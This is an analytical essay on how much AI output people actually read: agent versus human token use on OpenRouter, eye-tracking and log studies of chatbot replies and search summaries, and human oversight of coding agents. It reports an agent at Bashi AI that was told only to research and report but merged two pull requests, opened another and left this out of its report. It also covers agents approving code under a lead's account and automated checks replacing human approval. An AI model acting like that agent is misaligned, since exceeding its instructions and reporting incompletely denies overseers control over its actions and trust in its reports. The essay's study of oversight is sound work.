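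Agents can also waste tokens without producing anything. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), an industry commentary, describes agents that download irrelevant files or keep retrying after a failure when they should have stopped.

### When agents overtook people on OpenRouter

In August 2026, Walker published a chart that put agents' use of OpenRouter at 7.3 trillion tokens and people's at 1.4 trillion. Many outlets repeated the numbers but disagreed about when agents overtook people, what period the totals cover and how many of the tokens were cached.

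Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer as agentic token usage jumps 14x* (2026) dates the change to 6 February 2025, but the year should be 2026. OpenRouter places the change in early 2026, and agents still accounted for only 19% of its tokens in December 2025.

The 7.3 trillion and 1.4 trillion are almost certainly daily totals, although *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* calls them weekly. It also describes them as a seven-day moving average, which is a common way to smooth a daily series, and reports that agents' use had grown 14 times in six months while people's had grown 2.8 times. Working backwards gives the February level for each group:

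7.3 trillion ÷ 14 ≈ 0.52 trillion for agents

1.4 trillion ÷ 2.8 = 0.5 trillion for people

The two are nearly equal, as expected at the point where one overtook the other. They total about 1 trillion tokens. OpenRouter had already handled 5.4 trillion in the first week of December, so 1 trillion is far too low for a week in February but about right for a day.

The later figures are also consistent. A daily total of 8.7 trillion tokens in August equals 61 trillion a week, which is between the 28 trillion a week that SaaStr reported earlier in the year and the more than 127 trillion that OpenRouter handled in every full week from 28 September.

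The mistake affects other numbers. The same commentary reports that one application, Hermes Agent, used 1.5 trillion tokens in one week, which it puts at roughly 20% of all agent traffic. That percentage appears to come from dividing a weekly total by a daily one. If 1.5 trillion is a weekly figure, Hermes Agent's share was about 3%.

Renascence gives the cached share of agents' tokens as nearly 70%, but PPC Land (2026), summarising a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z, gives more than 85%. The commentary treats these as different measures without explaining the difference. A simpler explanation is that the share was rising quickly. OpenRouter puts it close to 60% in January and just under 90% in September, so more than 85% is plausible for August, and the 70% may be an average over several months.

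Agents' lead over people in token use has grown since August. They used about seven times as many tokens in the last week of September and 8.3 times as many in the week of 23 November. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that the head of the research firm Futurum expects the ratio to reach ten eventually, which now looks plausible.

### What agents' share looks like in other units

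Agents look more dominant when usage is measured in tokens than in spending or requests. In November 2026, they accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, but 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Nearly four in five outputs therefore went to customers whose software didn't behave like an agent.

Agents spend less per token than people because cached tokens are cheap. In the week of 9 November, agents paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens and people paid $0.41. With 8.3 times as many tokens, agents would be spending about 2.4 times as much as people. The guess in the August commentary was about twice as much, made without any billing data to test it.

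OpenRouter does not publish agents' share of output tokens, but its other figures allow an estimate. For every 100 tokens on the platform in November, about 79 came from agents and 9.5 from people. The other 11.5 came from customers that OpenRouter classes as mixed. Using September's output shares of 1% for agents and 12% for people gives

79 × 1% ≈ 0.8 output tokens from agents

9.5 × 12% ≈ 1.1 output tokens from people

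The mixed group adds between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points, depending on which of the other two groups it resembles. That makes output between 2% and 3.3% of the platform's tokens, and between 24% and 39% of that output is for agents. The 1% figure for agents is rounded, so the true range could be wider. Still, models on OpenRouter probably write more text for people and mixed customers combined than for agents, even though agents account for nearly four fifths of the tokens.

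The amount of text has also grown more slowly than the token count. OpenRouter's weekly total rose 46-fold between the first week of December 2025 and late November 2026, to 250 trillion tokens. If the output share fell from 6% to between 2% and 3.3% over the same period, the models were writing 15 to 25 times as much text a week by the end of it.

### How OpenRouter tells agents from people

OpenRouter doesn't know who is using its service, so it sorts API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, by how they are used. Each month every key gets a score from 0 to 1 based on seven signals, including how often it is used to call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly one request follows another. OpenRouter labels keys that score 0.5 or more as agentic, keys below 0.25 as human and the rest as mixed. It has not published the signals' exact weights, according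 to the August commentary, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

The two groups do behave very differently:

| October 2026 | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |

A key classed as "human" may be used by a program. For example, a shop's software could send one product description a minute for translation, with no tools and no follow-up questions. This might look much like a person typing, judging by the signals OpenRouter has disclosed, yet the translations could sit in a database for months before anyone opens them. OpenRouter warns of the opposite case, in which a person closely supervises a key classed as "agentic".

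The gaps between requests give a rough idea of what close supervision would involve. In a gap of 8.5 seconds, an average reader gets through about 45 tokens of prose. An average agentic request has 86,200 tokens, of which 1%, or about 860, are output. Those would take nearly three minutes to read. Nobody could read all of that before the next request, although a person might follow the visible remarks and skip the rest.

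For human keys, reading time is closer to the gap between requests. An average request has 3,500 tokens, of which 12%, or 420, are output. Reading those would take 80 seconds, while the median gap is 47 seconds. This is only weak evidence that people skim, because it compares a median gap with an average length, which a few very long answers can raise. Some of the 420 tokens are also reasoning that the user may never see, and a single key can serve an app with thousands of users whose requests overlap.

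OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are developers, and they choose models partly on price. In the week of 9 November, 73% of the platform's tokens went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the 2025 data, role-play made up more than half of the tokens for such models. The figures exclude use of the ChatGPT app and AI summaries on Google. They may be a fair guide to how developers' agents work, but they are little help in estimating the balance between agents and people worldwide. Aubakirova and colleagues nonetheless call the platform a representative lens on large-scale use, and SaaStr calls it a fair proxy for global trends.

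### Applying the shares to the world total

On OpenRouter, between 2% and 3.3% of tokens are output. If the same share applies to the roughly 400 trillion tokens processed worldwide each day, AI models write between 8 and 13 trillion tokens a day. If everyone alive shared the reading equally, at 317 tokens a minute, it would take each person three to five minutes a day. If the output share were 12% everywhere, it would take each person 18 minutes.

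In principle, humanity has enough time to read everything that AI models write, but the text is very unevenly spread. Willison's one request produced text that would take a working day to read, while billions of people made no requests. Much of the output is also reasoning or commands, which few people would choose to read.

The monthly total of 12 quadrillion tokens used in these sums now looks less reliable, because OpenRouter's traffic has grown about ninefold since the company put its share of the world's inference at 1%. If its share were still 1%, OpenRouter's 250 trillion tokens a week would imply a world total of about 107 quadrillion a month. That is hard to believe, because OpenRouter's traffic in late November was more than three quarters of what Google's API handled in the third quarter. OpenRouter's share has probably risen well above 1%, though the world total may also have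 grown faster than expected.

A provider could answer this question for its own service by publishing its output token count. OpenAI evidently keeps such records, since it has released comparisons between business customers, though these show growth and not the amount of text. According to PPC Land, output tokens roughly doubled at the typical firm, while the top tenth of firms increased theirs more than seventeenfold after April 2025.

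### Delegated work can still have a reader

Token counts do not show what the customer wanted from the model. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude, uses a model to classify conversations. In the September 2025 edition, 77% of API use was what Anthropic calls automation. Most of this is delegation, in which the customer hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth. The category also includes jobs in which the model keeps correcting its work in response to error messages, so pure delegation makes up somewhat less than 77%. The figure is more than a year old, and agents have become much more common since.

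The 77% figure for delegation describes how API requests were made, not whether anyone read the outputs. People often delegate a task because they want to read the result. For example, someone who asks for a translation of a letter from their landlord gives one instruction, makes no corrections and reads every word.

The same applies when the request comes from a company's software. An online shop's help desk might send Claude a customer's question about a refund, along with the returns policy and an instruction to write a reply. In the logs this looks like a complete task with no further discussion, but the customer will probably read the answer closely. A program that sorts the shop's invoices overnight may send requests in exactly the same form, and perhaps nobody reads its outputs unless a supplier complains.

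## Do people read the answers that chatbots and search engines give them?

Someone who types a question into a chatbot usually wants the answer, so they probably look at the reply. It is less certain that people read text they did not ask for, such as the AI summary above search results, the digest at the top of a long email or the notes an assistant writes after a meeting. They may have wanted something else, or may never open the message.

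### Replies that people ask for

The most direct evidence on whether people read chatbot replies comes from eye tracking by webcam. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye and mouse movements of 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, as they asked language models about topics from Wikipedia. About ten times a second, the software estimated which character of the reply each worker was looking at.

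On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of a reply than to the rest. They reached the end of short replies quickly and then reread them, but in long replies they spent longer near the start and moved on slowly. Individuals differed a great deal. Some read at a steady rate to the end, others stopped partway and went back to earlier text, and some barely read the reply at all.

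Some workers in this experiment barely read the replies, even though the design pushed them towards reading. They had to ask at least three questions, spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and write a summary afterwards. The researchers also screened for attention. Of the 83 workers who took part, 39 fell below a minimum for how long they looked at the reply boxes or how much of the text they viewed, and the researchers removed 24 workers after checking their summaries. Nearly half of these paid workers seemed to look at less of the text than the researchers wanted, although a poor webcam could give the same result. Because the experiment measured skimming and reading under supervision, the share of replies that people ignore at home could be higher or lower.

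*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used laboratory eye-trackers, which are more precise than webcams. Participants read and compared model replies, and the replies they preferred were longer than the ones they rejected. Agreeing to compare two texts largely commits a person to reading them, so the study provides evidence about how people read replies but not about how often they read them.

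A French experiment with ordinary users gives indirect evidence of skimming. The French Ministry of Culture runs compar:IA, a site where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either streamed a new answer, with the text appearing as the model wrote it, or showed the stored answer all at once.

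In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared votes on 265 texts that a site had both streamed to visitors and shown all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of its votes, excluding ties, when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, and more often called it superficial or incorrect.

The fact that identical text seemed less complete suggests that some voters didn't read both answers carefully. People may skim text that appears all at once but follow text that appears at a readable pace. They may also give more credit to an answer that seems to have taken work, even after reading all of it. The votes don't show which explanation is right, or whether anyone read either answer to the end.

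### Stopped and abandoned replies

A follow-up question is decent evidence that someone looked at the previous reply, but most people don't ask one. Chen and colleagues also studied 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which congestion at the model providers had slowed some answers. Each 2.7-fold increase in the wait for the first exchange cut the chance of a second question by 1.8 percentage points, or about 8% of the usual rate. That implies a usual rate of

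1.8 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 22%.

More than three quarters of visitors therefore stopped after one question, and presumably many of them had what they came for.

The same data give a rough idea of how many people leave before reading. Doubling the wait lowered the follow-up rate by 1.3 percentage points, or about 6% of all follow-up questions. If every lost question came from someone who gave up before seeing the answer, and visitors with no further question gave up at the same rate, doubling the wait would leave about another 6% of first replies unread. The real effect is probably smaller, since some people will read a slow answer but not continue. Chen and colleagues analysed 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, and found that slow replies discouraged people from continuing there too.

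Providers could count the replies that users stop midway. Aubakirova and colleagues note that OpenRouter's records include whether each request was cancelled, but no major chatbot company appears to publish the share of replies that users stop. That share would be ambiguous anyway, because people who press the stop button have often read enough to know that the answer is going wrong, and others may switch to another app and leave a complete reply unread. Ratings are no better, because only 1% to 3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to research that Chang, Gomez and colleagues cite.

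### Streaming text at reading speed

Reading speed matters to engineers who design the software that runs language models, because a server that generates text faster than the user reads it could use the spare time to process someone else's request.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Andes*, built a system on this principle. They assumed that people read 4.8 tokens a second, or 288 a minute, which is close to the 317 that Brysbaert's average implies. For speech they assumed 3.3 tokens a second. In one of their examples the server writes 11 tokens a second, so it needs to work on each request for only one second in every

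11 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 2.3 seconds.

In principle it could serve 2.3 times as many requests at once. A program on the user's device holds back any extra text and releases it at the assumed reading speed.

Andes decides which request to work on next by estimating how much each user's experience would suffer from a delay. The score for one reply is

quality = 1 − (total delay ÷ maximum delay).

The total delay is the sum of how late the user reads each token compared with an ideal timetable. The maximum is what that sum would be if the user read every token at the moment they read the last one. A score of 1 means the text never fell behind the reader. In tests, the system needed up to 61% fewer graphics processors for the same quality.

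The calculation assumes that everyone reads every token in order at a steady pace, and the system infers how much text is still unread from elapsed time alone. It does not account for users who skip to the last paragraph or step away. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, relax part of this assumption by slowing the text down where it is difficult and speeding it up where it is easy. They model how reading speed varies across users, then choose a pace that is fast enough for, for example, 99% of them. Their method cut computing by up to 16.8%, and a study with 300 participants found no loss of satisfaction. However, they restrict their work to people who actively read as the text arrives, and they leave out code generation and messages between agents.

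This literature contains a hint that people don't read every word. *TokenFlow* (2025) also takes its reading speeds from general data on readers, but it cites research in which users noticed interruptions when text arrived at less than about 12 tokens a second. That is about 540 words a minute, faster than the 450 that Carver gave for skimming. Some of those users may have been looking ahead for the part they needed, but others may have disliked the stuttering without reading faster than usual, so the threshold is weak evidence on its own.

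### AI summaries above search results

Google may show an AI Overview to people who didn't ask for a summary, and laboratory evidence suggests that people do look at these overviews. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed the same ten search tasks on an imitation of Google's results page. Participants fixed their eyes on the AI Overview for an average of 27.3 seconds, compared with 14.8 seconds for the ten ordinary results together. All 36 looked at an overview at least once, but only 25 looked at the tenth result.

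Placement alone probably doesn't explain this. Allawati and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which people paid most attention to the first ordinary result, even though advertisements sat above it.

The time per word gives an idea of how thoroughly the participants read. They spent 170 milliseconds on the overview for each word it contained. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, reading a word takes

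60,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 252 milliseconds,

so they spent about two thirds of the time that a complete reading would need. If we add the time their eyes spent moving between fixations, the figure rises to about three quarters. This would fit a group in which everyone skimmed, or one in which some people read the whole summary and others only a few lines. The wide variation between participants makes the second possibility likely.

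The researchers supplied the tasks and typed the queries in advance, though, and participants could not refine a search. Someone who types the name of their bank into Google to reach its login page has much less reason to look at a summary. The group was also unusually educated, since 26 of the 36 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews* measured how far people scrolled through the overviews. Growth Memo is a marketing newsletter, and two firms that sell search and AI visibility services sponsored the study. The researchers recorded the screens of 69 people in the United States, by The Decoder's count, as they did eight searches and talked about what they were doing. Among people who looked at an overview for at least five seconds, the median scroll depth was 30% of its height. The study reports that 86% of participants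 skimmed quickly and that they typically stayed on the overview for 30 to 45 seconds.

Growth Memo also gives an average scroll depth of 75%, which can't be right if the median is 30%. At least half of the values would be 30% or less and the rest could not exceed 100%, so the average could be at most

(30 + 100) ÷ 2 = 65%.

Growth Memo attributes the gap to a few outliers, but no outlier can exceed 100%. Its averages for different kinds of search range from 34% for discount codes to 54% for practical instructions, which suggests that the true average is between those figures.

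The newsletter concludes that seven in ten searchers never read past the first third of an overview. Scroll depth can't establish that, because people can read what fits on the screen without scrolling, or scroll to the bottom without reading. The five-second minimum also excludes people who ignored the overview altogether, the group it is most important to count.

### Browsing logs and the trouble with clicks

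Browsing logs cover people doing their own searches on their own devices. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on logs from 900 US adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. Of their 68,879 distinct searches, 18% produced an AI summary, and 58% of the participants made at least one search that did. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

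Pew had the addresses of the search pages but not their contents, so it had to infer which pages had shown a summary. It ran every search again in April and assumed that any summary that appeared then had also appeared in March. The median summary was 67 words long, which takes an average reader 17 seconds. Pew could not tell from the logged actions whether anyone read the summaries.

A year later, Pew's researchers improved their analysis of the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They checked whether the differences arose because summaries tend to appear for certain kinds of search. The differences remained after they accounted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits.

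In their model, when the page had an AI summary, the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher for a simple keyword search, but only about 18% higher for a search that began with a question word. If people were leaving because they had read the summary and got their answer, questions should probably show the larger increase. But on pages with no AI summary, people were already more likely to end the session after asking a question, perhaps because ordinary results often answer a question in the preview text.

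Whether someone clicks a link is weak evidence of whether they read the AI summary. Suppose that four people search for the boiling point of ethanol. Two close the browser without clicking, one after reading the summary and the other after ignoring it and finding the number in the text under an ordinary link. The other two click the same link, one because reading the whole summary made them curious about distillation and the other out of habit, without looking at the summary. The log can't distinguish the two people in each pair, although only one of them read the summary.

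Pew counted a session as ended whenever a person left the browser for five seconds or more, so replying to a text message would be enough. People also skipped links before AI summaries were common. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro, who found that 1,000 Google searches in the United States led to only 374 clicks on the open web. The 2026 paper compares the sites that households visit just before and after using ChatGPT and Google. This can show what led to a search and what followed it but, like the earlier counts, it doesn't show what anyone read in between.

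Even more detailed logs give only limited evidence of whether people read AI answers. *SearchLog* (2026), a browser extension for laboratory studies, saves the text of AI summaries along with users' actions because people may use a summary without clicking anything. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, used 6,589 records from a commercial search engine that tracks how long its AI overview stays in view. They point out that more than 30 seconds on a linked page, which search engines usually take as a good sign, may mean that the overview failed to answer the question or that it made the user curious. Time in view shows only how long the overview was on screen, not whether the user read it. Every record also includes a rating the user gave in a pop-up under the overview, so people who ignored the overview are probably underrepresented.

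| Study | People and setting | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, Gomez and colleagues | 59 paid workers at their own computers | Most attention on the early part of a reply | Skimming and reading, approximately |
| Allawati and colleagues | 36 people in a laboratory | 170 milliseconds per word of AI Overview | Skimming and reading |
| Growth Memo | 69 people on set tasks | Median scroll depth of 30% | Display |
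| Wang and colleagues | 5,400 users of a search engine | Time in view is ambiguous without context | Display |
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults in ordinary use | Clicks on 8% of visits with a summary, 15% without | Display, by inference |

### Email digests, meeting notes and forwarded text

The findings about search summaries don't fully apply to other text that people never asked for. A search summary appears while someone is looking at the screen for information, whereas meeting notes may arrive hours later, when everyone who attended already knows what happened. However, an assistant may send the same notes to twelve people, and the output counts as read if even one of them looks at it. An email summary sits above the original, so a careful recipient may skip the summary and read the email.

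People can also pass on AI text that they haven't read. A student might paste an AI-written essay into a homework form without looking at it. Only a survey that asks people whether they looked at the text can measure how often this happens. Surveys that ask whether people check AI output for accuracy don't measure this.

### A range for chat replies

These studies don't report what share of chat replies people at least partly read in ordinary use, so I assume a range of 80% to 98%, with 90% as a working value.

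ChatGPT's users sent an average of about 26 messages a week each in mid-2025. If they looked at 80% of the replies, the low end of the range, the average user would have left about five a week unseen. That seems like a lot for people who chose to ask, but it could happen if many of them send a question and forget to return to the tab, or ask for several versions of a text and open only one. At 98%, the high end, the average user would have missed about one reply every two weeks. Interruptions and lost connections alone might account for that many, so a higher figure is hard to defend.

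If between 2% and 20% of ChatGPT's replies go unseen, that would be 90 million to 880 million replies a day, based on roughly 4.4 billion messages a day.

The range covers only the reply shown on screen, not the intermediate outputs behind it. People probably read a much smaller share of replies in full, since even paid workers concentrated on the beginning of long answers. For AI summaries in search, the lower end of the range should be well below 80%, because many people use Google only to reach a site they already have in mind.

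## How much of an agent's work does its user see?

Users see a smaller share of a coding agent's output than of a chatbot's, because most of what the agent writes goes to other software. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add dark mode to a website. The agent opens six files, edits three of them, runs the tests twice and writes a summary. If each step takes one request, the model has produced twelve outputs, several of which probably include reasoning.

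How much of an agent's work users see depends on the tool and its settings. Coding agents typically show each action in a line or two and the closing summary in full, but shorten or hide the reasoning. Until August 2026, Claude Code also stopped to ask about many actions. By default, it requested approval for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but it could generally read files without asking (Mboizi 2026, *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*).

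The developer might approve each action, watch the job as it runs, read the finished changes, or read only the summary. Under Claude Code's old default, the share of the twelve outputs the developer sees would vary widely depending on which of these they did.

| What the developer does | Outputs they could read | Share of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each edit and command, then reads the summary | 3 edits, 2 test commands, summary | 50% |
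| Watches the whole job | all of them | 100% |
| Reads the finished changes and the summary | 3 edits, summary | 33% |
| Reads only the summary | summary | 8% |

Each share is a maximum, because people can approve a command without looking at it or look away while the actions scroll past. The finished changes also leave out anything the agent wrote and later replaced.

Someone who reads only an agent's summary depends on the agent to report what it did. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. Manji's team had told an agent to do research, report back and take no action. The agent merged two pull requests (proposed code changes that a team can review before adding them to a project) and opened another. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

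### How closely people supervise Claude

Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this increase may come from people changing a default they disliked, since Claude Code at the time asked for approval unless the user turned the prompts off.

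Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

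The reasons for interrupting give some idea of how many users were following the content. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the person had noticed something in the work. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice that without reading a word. Applying the 32% to experienced users gives

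9% × 32% ≈ 3% of turns

in which an interruption is decent evidence of reading. This is a minimum, because someone who watches a turn closely and finds nothing wrong has no reason to interrupt.

Most turns are short enough to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, enough time for an average reader to read roughly 240 tokens. But the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic employees also intervened less often, with the average falling from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December.

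In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That low share is somewhat reassuring, but a reversible mistake still remains in place until someone notices it.

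Claude produced all of these labels. For each tool call, it judged from the standing instructions and the conversation so far whether a person was involved. Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, but they checked the method against internal data where possible. They found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. For example, it may mistake a message the agent is moderating for a sign that a person is involved in the agent's work. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on human involvement.

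Even a correct label doesn't mean that anyone read the output. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort 2,000 holiday photos into folders, answers one question about the dates and goes to bed. The agent makes 300 tool calls overnight. Claude could reasonably label all 300 as having a human in the loop, because the conversation contains both the request and the answer. But the person read only the question and perhaps, the next morning, a summary.

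A person may still check the results of the remaining 27% of calls in another program. Anthropic can't see what its customers do with an agent's work afterwards. The sample counts tool calls rather than jobs, which gives long coding tasks more weight, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

Humans were less involved in harder tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

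### Approval prompts and their replacement

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic data reported by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

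A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a careful reader would approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, so they do object when they have a real choice to make. The approval rate also excludes actions that never triggered a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

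Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, an obviously dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

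The 13.6% figure is not the share of prompts that people read. Some testers may have read the command and missed the danger, and none of them had their own files at risk. Someone who glances at a command and clicks "yes" has also read it in the loose sense that this estimate uses. But the drop over the session probably happened because testers were paying less attention, since people presumably don't forget within an hour what a dangerous command looks like.

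In August, automatic checks became the default on several Claude Code plans. They review actions in the user's place, allowing those that seem safe and blocking those that seem risky. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar default for new users of the code editor Cursor. Only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user at all.

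Anthropic gives two reasons for the change, safety and uninterrupted work. Its evidence on safety comes from the experiment and from real sessions that its monitoring systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks, but the people who chose each mode may have differed in other ways. On uninterrupted work, a product manager quoted in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) says, "You can now run Claude and actually walk away." Business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

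Simon Willison objects to relying on AI for protection against prompt injection, which means malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads, because an AI check, unlike a conventional security rule, can give different results for the same input. He would rather have the operating system restrict which files and network connections an agent can use. Resilient Cyber, which quotes his objection, recommends using both, and argues that for many people the realistic alternative to an AI check is no check. The share of sessions that began with permissions switched off supports that argument.

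Even if an automated check outperforms a tired person on their fiftieth prompt, it may not outperform a person who sees three well-chosen prompts a day. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people can be useful reviewers when prompts are less frequent and concern more important things. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Replacing permission prompts with automatic checks may be safer, but it lowers the share of outputs that people read. A permission prompt was one of the few times the software showed a person an intermediate output and waited for a response. In the dark-mode example, a developer who otherwise reads only the summary could see 50% of the outputs with the prompts and 8% without them.

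### Who reviews AI-written pull requests?

Approval prompts cover an agent's intermediate steps, but many developers wait and read the finished code. Pull requests publicly record comments and approvals, so researchers can at least count how often a person left either.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by other AI systems for 23%, and some visible human participation for 16%. That participation could be slight, since the count of human comments includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me). Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent.

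The low figure has little to do with AI authorship. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of those written by agents and 30.8% of those written by people. The main difference was that people more often reviewed human-written code without an AI reviewer.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

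The two teams' results seem to conflict because they measured different things. For human-written code, Duma and colleagues found no visible human participation in 69% of pull requests, while Agarwal and colleagues found no human review in about 14%. A gap that large for ordinary human work must come mostly from differences in methods and samples. Duma and colleagues included unmerged pull requests and counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it.

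More recent figures from Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on public GitHub, are closer to the gloomier result. Its *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. Its *Autonomy* found that 54.5% of 268 had none in July and August.

| Study | Pull requests by agents | Period | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 in popular projects, merged or not | 2025 | 84% |
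| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged | Mid-2025 | over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged | Early 2026 | about 14% |
| Amplifying | 230 merged, in larger or company-owned projects | May–June 2026 | 44.3% |
| Amplifying | 268 merged, in larger or company-owned projects | July–August 2026 | 54.5% |

Amplifying's samples are small, and even if they were random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points each way. For most agents it took 120 pull requests, each from a different project, so a hobby project counts as much as one with thousands of contributors. Small projects seem to review less. For Claude Code, 44.4% of pull requests in the larger or company-owned projects had a human reviewer, compared with 31.7% across all projects. The rate also varied between agents, from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 13.3% for ZCode.

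Someone probably did read many of the apparently unreviewed changes. GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests opened from their own account, so a programmer who works alone can read every line an agent wrote and merge it without leaving a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones examined only by their author. AI-written code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. The developer requested the code, so their reading counts toward whether anyone read it.

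### Approvals that nobody may have read

The records can also make human review look more common than it was. Manji examined pull requests at Bashi AI, where every change to the main version of the product needed approval from someone other than its author. After the team began enforcing this rule consistently, all 263 changes had a valid approval. But for 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account.

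Manji was that technical lead, and had made some of the decisions personally and left others to the agents, without recording which. Both kinds of decision look identical on GitHub. For 57 of the 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work, so an agent may have both written and approved it without anyone looking. Automatic approval is also becoming an ordinary feature. Since September 2026, GitHub's own Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

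In October, one of the startup's engineers approved eight related pull requests within about ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. Together they changed 1,325 lines. If the engineer had done all the reading in that time, the pace would have been

1,325 ÷ 600 ≈ 2.2 lines a second.

The engineer may have started earlier, though. One of the two engineers told Manji that AI agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. That engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Someone may review a change responsibly this way while reading very little of the code.

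Manji asked both engineers whether they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. On a scale from 1 to 5, one answered 3 and the other 4. The one who answered 3 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." (A diff lists the lines that a change adds or removes.) They may have overstated their reading because their manager was asking, and two people are too few to generalize from. Larger surveys tend to cover other questions. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* used answers from developers at more than 400 companies about how much code AI had written without major human rewrites. Those answers don't show how much of the code developers read, because a developer might leave code unchanged with or without reading it.

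### Time spent on review

Studies of review time mostly measure how long work waits for review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last.

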